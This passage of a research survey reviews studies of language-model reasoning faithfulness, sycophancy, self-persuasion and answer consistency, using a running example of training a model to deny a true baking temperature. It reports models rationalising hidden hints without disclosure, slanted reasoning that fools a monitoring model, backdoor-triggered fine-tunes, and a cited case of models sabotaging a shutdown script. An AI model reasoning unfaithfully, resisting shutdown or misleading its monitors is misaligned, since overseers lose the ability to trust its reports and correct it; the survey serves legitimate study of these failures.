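The main test also asked the model what it thought the right response was before it went through the principles, which may encourage it to defend its first answer. Without that question, the models obeyed more often, but obedience still fell over training in most settings, though less smoothly. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one model. Their reasoning scores matter in practice because the slanted reasoning increasingly led a small monitoring model to approve answers that it correctly flagged when it saw them without the reasoning.

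This matters to a developer training a rejection because rewarding the answer was enough to slant the models' reasoning, without anyone asking for it. However, the models' habit conflicted with an instruction, rather than with the evidence, as it would in a model trained to deny a true claim. A closer test would reward the cake model for saying 450°F, then give it reports of burnt cakes and tell it to follow the evidence. The judge also read only the text, so its ratings don't show whether slanted reasoning produced an answer or merely accompanied it.

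Chess gives some evidence on that last point, because a program can check whether a line of reasoning fits the move. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, fine-tuned a model to name the best move directly, then applied reinforcement learning. The model played well, but its reasoning was inconsistent with its moves. When they fine-tuned on sequences of several moves instead, it played about as well and its reasoning matched its moves. By analogy, training on bare denials may prepare a model poorly for reinforcement learning if the developer wants its reasoning to be consistent with its answers. The analogy is limited because a false denial has no good reasons for the model to learn, as a good chess move does.

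Models can also differ in how openly they depart from what a task requires. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined tasks that required models to stick to a source document. In 65.1% of its chains of thought, Claude argued that the document was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the document without saying so. The paper treats Claude's pattern as the greater danger to readers of the reasoning, because it looks responsible. But if Claude departed from the document because it judged the document false, its reasoning was faithful, and a reader who knew the task could see what had happened.

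### What activations reveal before the reasoning begins

If a model has settled on an answer before it reasons, its activations might show this before it writes anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an answer that the researchers had written into the model's own earlier turn, or a piece of code marking one option as correct. They then sorted the responses:

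- *Motivated*: the model switched to the hinted answer.
- *Aligned*: the model gave the hinted answer, but also gave it without the hint.
- *Resistant*: the model kept its own different answer.

They use "motivated reasoning" to mean something closer to what this report calls rationalisation, because they looked for a model that adopts the hinted answer and then argues for it without mentioning the hint. They used a keyword filter to remove responses that did mention it.

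A probe trained on activations from just before the reasoning began predicted which cases would become motivated, with an AUC between 65% and 82% (guessing would give 50%). On the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned responses, it did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model that was given the whole chain of thought. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano on all three models, though only slightly on Llama.

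The researchers also tracked whether a probe could identify the option named in the hint as the reasoning progressed. In one middle layer of Qwen3-8B, on one set of questions, the probe's accuracy started at 99%, fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, and rose back to 95% by the end. This suggests that the model returned to the hint as it settled on its answer. But at the end of the reasoning, probes could often identify the hinted option even when the model had ignored it, so a probe's success doesn't prove that the model used the hint.

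Some of the motivated responses may have been reasonable. An expert's suggestion is evidence, and a model that is unsure of an answer should probably give the suggestion some weight. The models followed hints least often on algebra, where they could check the answer, and more often on common-sense questions. Even when following a hint is sensible, a response that doesn't mention the hint is unfaithful.

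A trained rejection has no hint to remove, so the nearest equivalent is to ask the original model the same questions and study the cases where training changed the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't try this, so their probes may not work on trained rejections. They also haven't shown that the features their probes detect help cause the answer.

### How often models admit what influenced them

The hint experiments began in 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options to favour one answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured answer, wrote detailed arguments for it even when it was wrong, and never mentioned the order. Later models that write long chains of thought did better, but still usually failed to mention the hint. In a 2025 experiment that the same paper describes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet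 acknowledged a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's reasoning isn't always honest even without a planted hint. A model asked whether X is greater than Y, and separately whether Y is greater than X, may answer yes both times and argue for each answer, though at least one of the arguments must be wrong. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where it had made up a plausible derivation for an answer it had been given.

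*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) found no consistent link between whether a model's answer was correct and whether it was faithful to the model's reasoning. Answers tended to be less faithful when the model was less certain of them, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80 across models and sets of questions. If this carries over to trained denials, the model's reasons would be least trustworthy when the training had left it unsure whether to answer 350°F or 450°F.

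*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as in a long calculation. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model can give a trained denial without any working, so the reasoning that accompanies it is the kind researchers have least reason to trust.

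Asking a model to give reasons before it answers doesn't reliably correct a bias either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly four models favoured an option because of its position in the list, with zero meaning no preference. When the models explained their reasoning before choosing, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.17 to 2.63. The bias also grew in the other three models, and in one of them it reversed direction.

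### How training rewards agreement with the user

A sycophantic model also arrives at a favoured answer, but the user supplies that answer during the conversation. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues argued in 2023 that preference training, of which RLHF is one form, teaches models to agree with users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) summarises Sharma's results as showing that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants, and that both people and the models trained to predict their preferences often chose well-written sycophantic answers.

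Yang and colleagues tested whether preference training is the main cause, using three families of small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The percentages below come from three tests, which measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objected, how often it agreed with a user's stated opinion (50% would be neutral), and how often it was too accommodating when giving advice.

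| Test | Model | After original training | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
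| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Accommodates when advising | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase late in training, in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came from a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

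Sharma and colleagues' mechanism still seems to exist. In all three families, the preferred answers in the training data matched an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more closely than the rejected ones did. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in ordinary fine-tuning, and these matched the pattern about as closely on average. Yang and colleagues also concede that stronger models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote many of those examples. Human preferences may therefore have had an indirect effect that the experiment couldn't measure.

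If every training example shows a user who doubts 350°F and a model that agrees, the model may learn to agree with users rather than to reject 350°F. Adding examples in which the user defends 350°F and the model disagrees would help prevent this.

### Whether the user's view changes the model's judgement

In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), researchers asked a model whether someone was in the wrong for not tipping when picking up food, and it answered no in 14 of 15 attempts. When the user added the opinion that the person was in the wrong, it answered yes in four out of five. The model might have changed its assessment or told the user what they wanted to hear.

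Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to separate these possibilities by changing the audience. They asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, multiple-choice questions in which the user endorsed a wrong answer. They told the models that either the user or only a private grader would see the reply. A model that was only being polite should have followed the user less when the user couldn't see its answer, but the wrong suggestion shifted the models' answers about as much in both cases. A separate check showed that the models understood who the audience was.

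The source of a claim mattered more than the audience did. The models followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and did so more often as the source's stated accuracy improved. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually switched to the source's. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy about facts consists largely of giving the user's word too much weight as evidence. However, a learned habit of agreeing might persist even when there is nobody to please. The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish a model's beliefs beyond what appears in its output.

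Evidence from inside the models supports their view, at least for plainly stated opinions. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model answered correctly until the user named a wrong answer. They used activation patching, replacing activations one layer at a time with those from a run without the opinion, to find which layers restored the correct answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, but the model retrieved its answer only from layer 17 onwards. So the opinion influenced which answer the model retrieved.

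They traced the opinion to a small number of *attention heads*, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. Switching off a few of these heads removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on plain questions. The signal was spread over more heads in the two other models they tested.

When the user applied pressure only by asking "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original correct answer. That looks more like a model overriding a judgement it has already made. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier study that interpreted sycophancy in general as this kind of late override, so researchers don't agree on how far Chen and colleagues' account extends.

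Their experiments also involved no chain of thought. In models that reason before answering, *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that activations at the end of each sentence could predict how strongly the model leaned towards the user's wrong answer, accounting for 48% to 74% of the variation in two of the models it tested. The written reasoning may not show this leaning, so *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) scores the reasoning and the answer separately, because a model can write a clean-looking argument and still end by agreeing with the user.

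Suppose a model trained to give a false baking temperature for cake goes back to the true one, 350°F, when a user objects. To tell whether it is deferring to the user or still believes the true temperature, a researcher can push it towards 350°F in some conversations and 550°F in others. If it moves to 550°F as readily as to 350°F, it is deferring to the user. If it moves only to 350°F, the old belief is the better explanation.

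### What it costs to train agreement away

*Not One Belief* (2026) cites an early success in reducing sycophancy, in which Jerry Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on simple synthetic examples. But making a model more stubborn would also lower its score on most sycophancy tests, and Shapira and colleagues found signs that this happens. They measured how often models changed their answers when someone disagreed, using equal numbers of right and wrong corrections. Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but also harder to correct. It followed the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When a reliable source replaced the user, the figures were 27% and 98%.

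Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect. The more they reduced a model's deference to users, the more they also reduced its learning from reliable sources, with a correlation of 0.87 for the four recent models.

To test whether sycophancy and learning from reliable sources depend on the same weights, the researchers looked for the weights that most supported sycophancy in two smaller models and set 1,000 of them to zero in each. Sycophancy fell and scores on general tests hardly changed, but the models also accepted fewer correct answers from experts and textbooks. The researchers then searched for 1,000 weights that support learning from reliable sources, and about a third were the same as in the first search. Repeating the first search with new examples reproduced 70% to 85% of its weights, so the overlap between the two behaviours is substantial but far from complete.

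A model's tendency to give in to challenges that contain no new information may be easier to remove without this side effect. *Not One Belief* found that such challenges made models abandon correct answers but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones, so a model loses little by ignoring them. Chen and colleagues found that models use a separate set of attention heads for "Are you sure?", which suggests developers could target this tendency separately.

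Removing sycophancy about facts may not remove it for opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to detect one kind and tested them on the other. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on facts detected sycophancy about opinions with an AUC of 0.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.61, not far above chance. A developer who trained a model not to be sycophantic about facts would have to test separately whether it was sycophantic about opinions.

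### Whether arguing for a view persuades the arguer

One way to train a model to reject a conclusion is to have it write arguments against that conclusion. People who write such arguments sometimes persuade themselves. In the standard experiment, psychologists ask people to write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose, then measure their attitudes again. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran et al., 2025) describes a large body of work showing that attitudes often shift towards the essay's position. The shift is stronger, or only appears, when people believe they chose to write the essay. An employee whose boss ordered the essay can attribute writing it to the order.

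Psychologists disagree about the cause. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel discomfort when they act against their beliefs, and relieve it by changing those beliefs. Under self-perception theory, people work out what they think partly by observing what they do, whether or not they feel discomfort.

Lehr and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on GPT-4o. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. They then asked it to rate Putin's leadership on four questions, and told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. Its ratings were 2.2 standard deviations higher after a favourable essay than after the control essay, and 1.8 lower after a critical one.

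That could just mean that favourable text in a prompt makes favourable text more likely to follow. The researchers ran a second study with 900 conversations to test this. In half, they ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the rest, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. The gap between the ratings after favourable and critical essays was 3.2 standard deviations when the model was ordered to write and 4.2 when it seemed to have a choice. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, didn't explain this. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of the human self.

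These effects are much larger than in people, but the comparison is misleading because they are measured in standard deviations. Repeated answers from one model would normally vary less than the answers of 150 different people, so the same difference would count as a larger effect.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reject the conclusion. They argue that everything a model does in a conversation depends on the text in front of it, so the wording about choice can have an effect without the model having a self. Small and apparently irrelevant changes to a prompt often have large effects. They also report in the preprint of their commentary that an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it, which counts against the idea that the model was reconciling its opinion with its own behaviour.

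In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that they claimed only that the model mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also say that new data refute the finding about authorship. Even if authorship does not matter, the effect of choice would still need explaining. An experiment could help settle this by showing the model someone else's essay, telling it that the writer either chose the topic or was ordered to write, and seeing whether the ratings differ. If they did, the model would be responding to the idea of a free choice rather than to a choice of its own.

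Both sides of the dispute about selfhood accept that GPT-4o gave different opinions after writing one essay, even though it was told to set the essay aside. For training a rejection, this result matters more than the dispute. If a researcher asks the cake model to argue for 450°F and then, in the same conversation, asks what it believes, the argument it just wrote will affect its answer.

### Effects that end with the conversation

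Longer conversations can produce similar shifts without anyone asking for an essay. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, recorded models' positions, gave them something to do, and asked again. In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures and thinkers. The researchers measured behaviour as well as stated opinion, by giving the model a task in which each available action implied a position. These are the percentages of cases in which the position changed:

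| Model | Stated opinion after debate | Behaviour after debate | Stated opinion after reading | Behaviour after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

When another model used facts to persuade it, GPT-5 changed its stated opinion 72.7% of the time. Stated opinions mostly changed in the first few rounds of persuasion, while behaviour kept shifting as the conversation went on. Asking a model for its opinion early in a conversation could therefore miss a later change in its behaviour.

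The debate figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions, since the researchers picked safety requests on which the two models disagreed. Each model also heard the other's arguments while making its own, so the figures don't show how much it persuaded itself. Surprisingly, in the reading experiments, the shifts didn't consistently shrink when the researchers hid the sentences most relevant to each question. The researchers suggest that the general slant of the text matters more than specific information about the topic, though their method for finding relevant sentences was rough.

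None of this changed any weights, so a user who starts a new conversation, without stored memories of the old one, gets the model's original opinions back. The same is true of the essays on Putin, the planted hints and the users' wrong suggestions. But the habits that Howe and Carroll trained were in the weights, and they persisted in new conversations even when the system prompt contained instructions against them.

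A developer could try to make a conversational shift permanent by fine-tuning the model on the essays it wrote against 350°F. But the same essays would change the weights in the same way whoever wrote them, and whether or not the writer had a choice. Reinforcement learning is closer to self-persuasion because the model trains on arguments it has just produced. Rewarding the final answer also strengthens the reasoning before it, including any slant in that reasoning.

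## Whether answers hold across rewordings and repeated questions

In the experiments with hints, essays and debates, something new in the conversation changed the model's answer. A model can also give contradictory answers when nothing important has changed. The cake model might recommend 450°F in one conversation and 350°F in the next, and a researcher who asked only once could mistake either answer for one the model gives consistently.

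### Four kinds of consistency

Researchers use "consistency" for at least four things, and a model can have one without the others:

| Consistency | What a researcher compares | How the cake model might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Across paraphrases | Answers to one question in different words | It says 450°F, but about 175°C when asked in Celsius. |
| Across repeated samples | Several answers to exactly the same prompt | It says 450°F in 15 conversations and 350°F in five. |
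| Across linked questions | Answers that logically constrain each other | It says 450°F is right, and also that standard recipes say 350°F and are right. |
| Between stated belief and choice | A stated probability and a decision that depends on it | It gives 350°F a 5% chance of being right, then sets the oven to 350°F. |

Repeated samples differ because a model usually draws each token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often.

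A model's answers can differ without contradicting each other. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, give ambiguity as one of two reasons why even a coherent model's answers might vary. "How hot should the oven be?" doesn't say whether the oven has a fan, so a model could assume it doesn't and answer 350°F, then assume it does and answer 325°F the next time. The paper also cites an experiment in which models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down. This looked like self-preservation, but it largely stopped once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task.

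The other reason is that a model forced to choose between two options must name one even if it has no preference, and trivial cues may decide which. Researchers measured models' preferences by making them choose which country's citizens to save. When a later team added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Identical answers can be misleading too, because a model that has memorised a reply may give it in every wording.

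### Early tests on facts, values and politics

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested BERT and similar models, which predate today's chatbots and fill in a missing word. They wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. For example, "*Homeland* premiered on ___" and "*Homeland* originally aired on ___" have the same answer. To make the task easier, they let the models choose only from plausible answers.

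The best model gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs, ranging from 92% for capital cities to 44% for ownership. For example, it correctly said that Adriaan Pauw was born in Amsterdam, but also said that he was native to Madagascar. It was more consistent about facts it got right in at least one wording (65.2%) than about the rest (48.1%). A baseline program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

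Political opinions seemed even less stable. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, used a popular test made up of 62 propositions to agree or disagree with, with no neutral option. They introduced each proposition in ten slightly different ways and removed the randomness from the models' answers, so only the wording could change them. Mistral 7B gave contradictory answers on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

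The format of the question also affected the answers. When the researchers asked for an opinion piece or a blog post instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so something about the format probably caused the shift.

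Indifference between the options may explain part of this result. To get an answer, the researchers told the models that they had to pick an option "or I will lose my job". Without such pressure, this version of GPT-3.5 picked an option for only one of the 62 propositions.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*. They used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, in four languages, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the 165 human participants, or more so, across paraphrases and across related questions on one topic. The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as national parks.

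Fine-tuning seems to have made the models' consistency vary more from topic to topic. On a scale from 0 (no variation) to about 0.46 (complete reversal), the chat version of Llama 3 scored 0 for related questions about women's rights and about 0.4 for questions about euthanasia, while the version without chat training scored about 0.1 and 0.2. Some of the variation on euthanasia may be reasonable, since someone can oppose it morally and still want it to be legal.

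The two studies disagree partly because they tested different models and partly because they counted differently. Röttger and colleagues counted a proposition as contradictory if any of the ten wordings gave an opposing answer. If each wording had a 3% chance of flipping the answer, about 26% of propositions (1 − 0.97¹⁰) would have at least one flip. Mistral's result was close to that, although its contradictions were concentrated in a few propositions. Averaging over all the wordings would make the same model look quite stable.

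### What newer models show

Newer models still change their answers when the wording changes, though less often on some tests. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared answers to standard multiple-choice questions with answers to five paraphrases of each. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions of about 70% to 85% of the questions. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every model, including GPT-5, changed its position on at least one political topic when the wording changed, and Mistral did so on 11.

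*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five recent models each gave the same moral verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. Letting them reason first didn't make them more consistent. But with only ten pairs, each model's true rate could be about 20 percentage points away from its score.

Answers to an identical prompt are usually more stable. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial), twice a day for 30 days. A chatbot's two scores for the same action on the same day had opposite signs less than 1% of the time for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini.

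Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev attributes this mainly to the order of the list, which changed daily, because one more day of news could hardly affect a judgement of actions taken months or years earlier. Some larger shifts came from companies updating their models. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's scores were different on exactly the days when its stated knowledge cutoff was later. A researcher who tests the cake model through a public website could therefore mistake the effect of an unannounced update for a contradiction in the model's answers.

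Smaller models can still give inconsistent answers when a question is repeated. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) gave models profiles of survey respondents and had them predict each respondent's answers to two questions ten times. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement among the repeated predictions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77.

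Newer versions of a model aren't always more consistent. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured whether models treat politically opposed prompts alike in tone and helpfulness. GPT-5 averaged 64.7%, GPT-5.2 averaged 43.0%, and GPT-5.5 averaged 57.2%.

### Asking the same question twenty times

Graham and colleagues wanted a test that would count only serious contradictions. They wrote 175 questions, keeping them short and clear to rule out ambiguity. Each question has either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, to make indifference unlikely. In one, a user who has had four beers asks whether it's fine to drive home. Others ask the model what tools it has, or what it would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control. The model may answer in any way, and answering every time that it has no preference counts as one position.

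They put each question to each model 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the 20 answers together and sorted them into groups, so that answers in different groups were ones no single speaker could sincerely hold at once. The spread of the answers is the *entropy*

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives an effective number of positions, which is the number of equally common positions that would produce the same entropy. Suppose the researchers asked the cake model for the right temperature and all its answers were either 450°F or 350°F:

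| Split of 20 answers | Calculation | Entropy (nats) | Effective positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–0 | −1 log 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 15–5 | −0.75 log 0.75 − 0.25 log 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| 10–10 | −0.5 log 0.5 − 0.5 log 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |

The measure rises quickly when even a minority of answers conflict with the rest, so a 15–5 split scores about four fifths as high as an even split. It doesn't depend on which answer is true, so twenty identical answers score zero whether the answer is 450°F or 350°F.

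The 16 ordinary models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged about 0.06 nats. A model would get that score if it gave one inconsistent answer in 20 on three out of ten questions and was fully consistent on the rest. The fine-tuned models scored 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher. All were versions of GPT-4.1 trained on narrow data such as insecure code, answers that cheat on a task, or slanted answers about economics. When asked "Who are you?" 20 times, the original GPT-4.1 always took the same position, while the version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities.

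The result doesn't seem to depend much on the judging model. A smaller judge agreed with the main one in 92% of cases on whether a set of answers held one position or several, and the main judge correctly sorted all 87 artificial sets with known groupings. The choice of questions is a bigger concern. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the questions with clear answers tend to be the ones developers train chatbots to answer, which may favour the ordinary models. Some of the ordinary models' consistency could come from memorised safety answers, such as never telling someone to drive after drinking.

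A general loss of ability could also explain some of the contradictions. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94%, the model trained on insecure code scored 78%, and the model trained to cheat scored 74%. The latter two were also the least consistent. But several other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without doing worse at mathematics, so lost ability can't be the whole cause.

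The researchers tried several changes to the training data, including adding written reasoning to the answers. This reduced entropy by 0.27 nats for the insecure-code model and 0.33 for the cheating model, though both remained far less consistent than ordinary models. Their mathematics scores also recovered, to 93% and 85%, so they may have become more consistent partly because they were less damaged. The clearest evidence that the reasoning itself improves consistency comes from a model trained on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. Its entropy fell by 0.16 nats, while its mathematics score was 95% with or without the reasoning.

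Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples worked better, and brought the economics models back to the level of the original. Slocum and colleagues had found that mixing in web pages stops an implanted fact from turning up in unrelated answers, and the same dilution may explain this result. However, Graham and colleagues ran only a few trials, and mixing may not always be enough. They also trained a Hitler model on mostly ordinary answers, with the Hitler answers appearing only after a trigger. After the trigger, that model still confused itself with its user. Their results on a more conversational tone conflict. They found no clear effect in the main comparison, but list it among the changes that restored consistency in a second test.

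The second test also separates random contradictions from ones caused by wording. The researchers asked 20 factual questions in three ways, such as neutrally, with the offer of a tip, and with a threat. They split the total entropy into two parts:

$$H(G) = I(G;V) + H(G \mid V),$$

where *G* is the group an answer falls into and *V* is the version of the question. *H*(*G* | *V*) is the average spread within one version, and *I*(*G*;*V*) is the extra spread that appears when the versions are pooled. A cake model that always said 350°F to polite users and always said 450°F to rude ones would have only the second kind. In the fine-tuned models that varied noticeably, the spread within one version was several times larger. Most of their contradictions were therefore random, and paraphrases alone would have been a poor way to find them.

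None of these models learned to reject a particular claim, so the size of the effect may be different in the cake model. But if a narrowly trained model gives the old answer a few times in 20, the cause may still be that its answers are unstable in general, rather than that it is retaining the old conclusion. A researcher can check by asking about control claims 20 times too.

### Whether stronger models contradict themselves more

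Graham and colleagues also dispute an influential finding by Alexander Hägele and colleagues that models become less coherent as they grow. That study divides a model's error into a systematic part, which stays the same between samples, and a random part, and reports

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

The trouble is that as a model improves, its usual answer is correct more often, and then only the random part of the error remains. If two models each depart from their usual answer once in nine attempts, the one whose usual answer is correct scores 1.0, the maximum, while the one whose usual answer is wrong scores 0.125.

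Graham and colleagues also measured the same data in four other ways, including entropy and how often two samples disagree. In all three model families, all four measures showed less inconsistency in the largest model than in the smallest. The older measure may still be useful for identifying what kind of error remains, but it can't show that a model contradicts itself more. It would also give the cake model a good score for consistently repeating the falsehood it was trained on.

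### Choices that contradict stated beliefs

Smolin and Wilder found that highly capable models mostly make decisions that fit the probabilities they state. Small models do much worse. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and tried to reduce this mismatch by fine-tuning.

They wrote up cases from 20 public datasets, such as a student who has passed none of the courses in the first two semesters. They first asked for the probability of an event (here, that the student drops out), then presented the same case with a decision and its costs. If *p* is the model's probability, the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*c*_FP and the expected cost of holding back is *pc*_FN, where *c*_FP is the cost of acting needlessly and *c*_FN the cost of failing to act when needed. The model should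 act when *p* is at least

$$p^* = \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}}.$$

If needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the threshold for offering support is a dropout risk of about 9%. A model that estimates the risk at 30% should therefore offer support, because the expected cost is 70 with support and 300 without it.

When the models were asked for an immediate answer, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the belief it had stated in the same response. The models also changed their beliefs when they were shown the costs, by roughly 0.16 to 0.24 beyond random variation, although the costs are not evidence about the student. Writing out the reasoning first reduced the contradictory decisions of the three strongest models to between 5% and 8%.

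The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own earlier probability and the action that followed from it. They never trained it on what had happened to the student, so the training aimed at coherence rather than accuracy. Decision errors fell for all six models trained to answer immediately, including on subjects absent from the training. But when the costs took an unfamiliar form, such as a bet instead of an insurance payment, the error rate was still between 16% and 43%. Three of the models trained to write out their reasoning did worse on unfamiliar forms than the untrained versions given the same instruction. The models had apparently learned both the general rule and how to handle particular layouts.

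Longer tasks produce a similar fault. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) studied models that gather evidence over several steps and write down which answers are still possible. The models committed to one answer on 3% to 68% of the turns when their own list still contained several. Rewarding successful outcomes helped little. In one set of games, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs reduced the rate of premature answers from 64.2–95.1% in untrained models that listed their beliefs to 34.5–43.1%.

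Training a model to act on its stated answers could hide evidence of a trained denial. Yamin and colleagues treat a model's stated answer as its belief. The cake model answers 450°F, so their method would also train it to set the oven to 450°F. A researcher could then no longer detect the denial by comparing the model's answers with its oven settings, even if a truth probe still classified 350°F as true.

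### Training a model to answer alike

Elazar and colleagues also tried to make BERT more consistent. For every pair of paraphrases *n* and *m*, they penalised the difference between the model's predicted answers:

$$L_c = \sum_{n<m} \left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_n \,\|\, Q_m) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_m \,\|\, Q_n) \right].$$

*Q*ₙ is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers under wording *n*, and *D*_KL measures how much two such sets differ. The formula doesn't include the right answer, so a model can satisfy it by giving the same wrong answer every time.

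The researchers therefore combined it with BERT's ordinary training. After training on three kinds of fact, consistency on 25 others rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and accuracy rose from 45.6% to 47.4%. The ordinary training alone accounted for almost half the gain in consistency. Without the ordinary training, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained only for consistency answered "Yes" to every question about medical images.

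Consistency training can improve accuracy by itself. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a model that looks up documents before answering was rewarded only for giving similar answers to paraphrased questions, and its accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose from 51.5% to 61.0%. The paper suggests that true answers tend to recur across wordings while invented ones vary, so rewarding agreement favours the truth. This works only when wrong answers vary. If a developer has trained a model to say 450°F however the question is worded, rewarding agreement favours that false answer.

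Another approach, used in *RoParQ* (2025), is to fine-tune a model to restate each question, write a paraphrase, and verify that its answer stays the same. This makes the comparison visible, but the model could still be comparing two recited answers.

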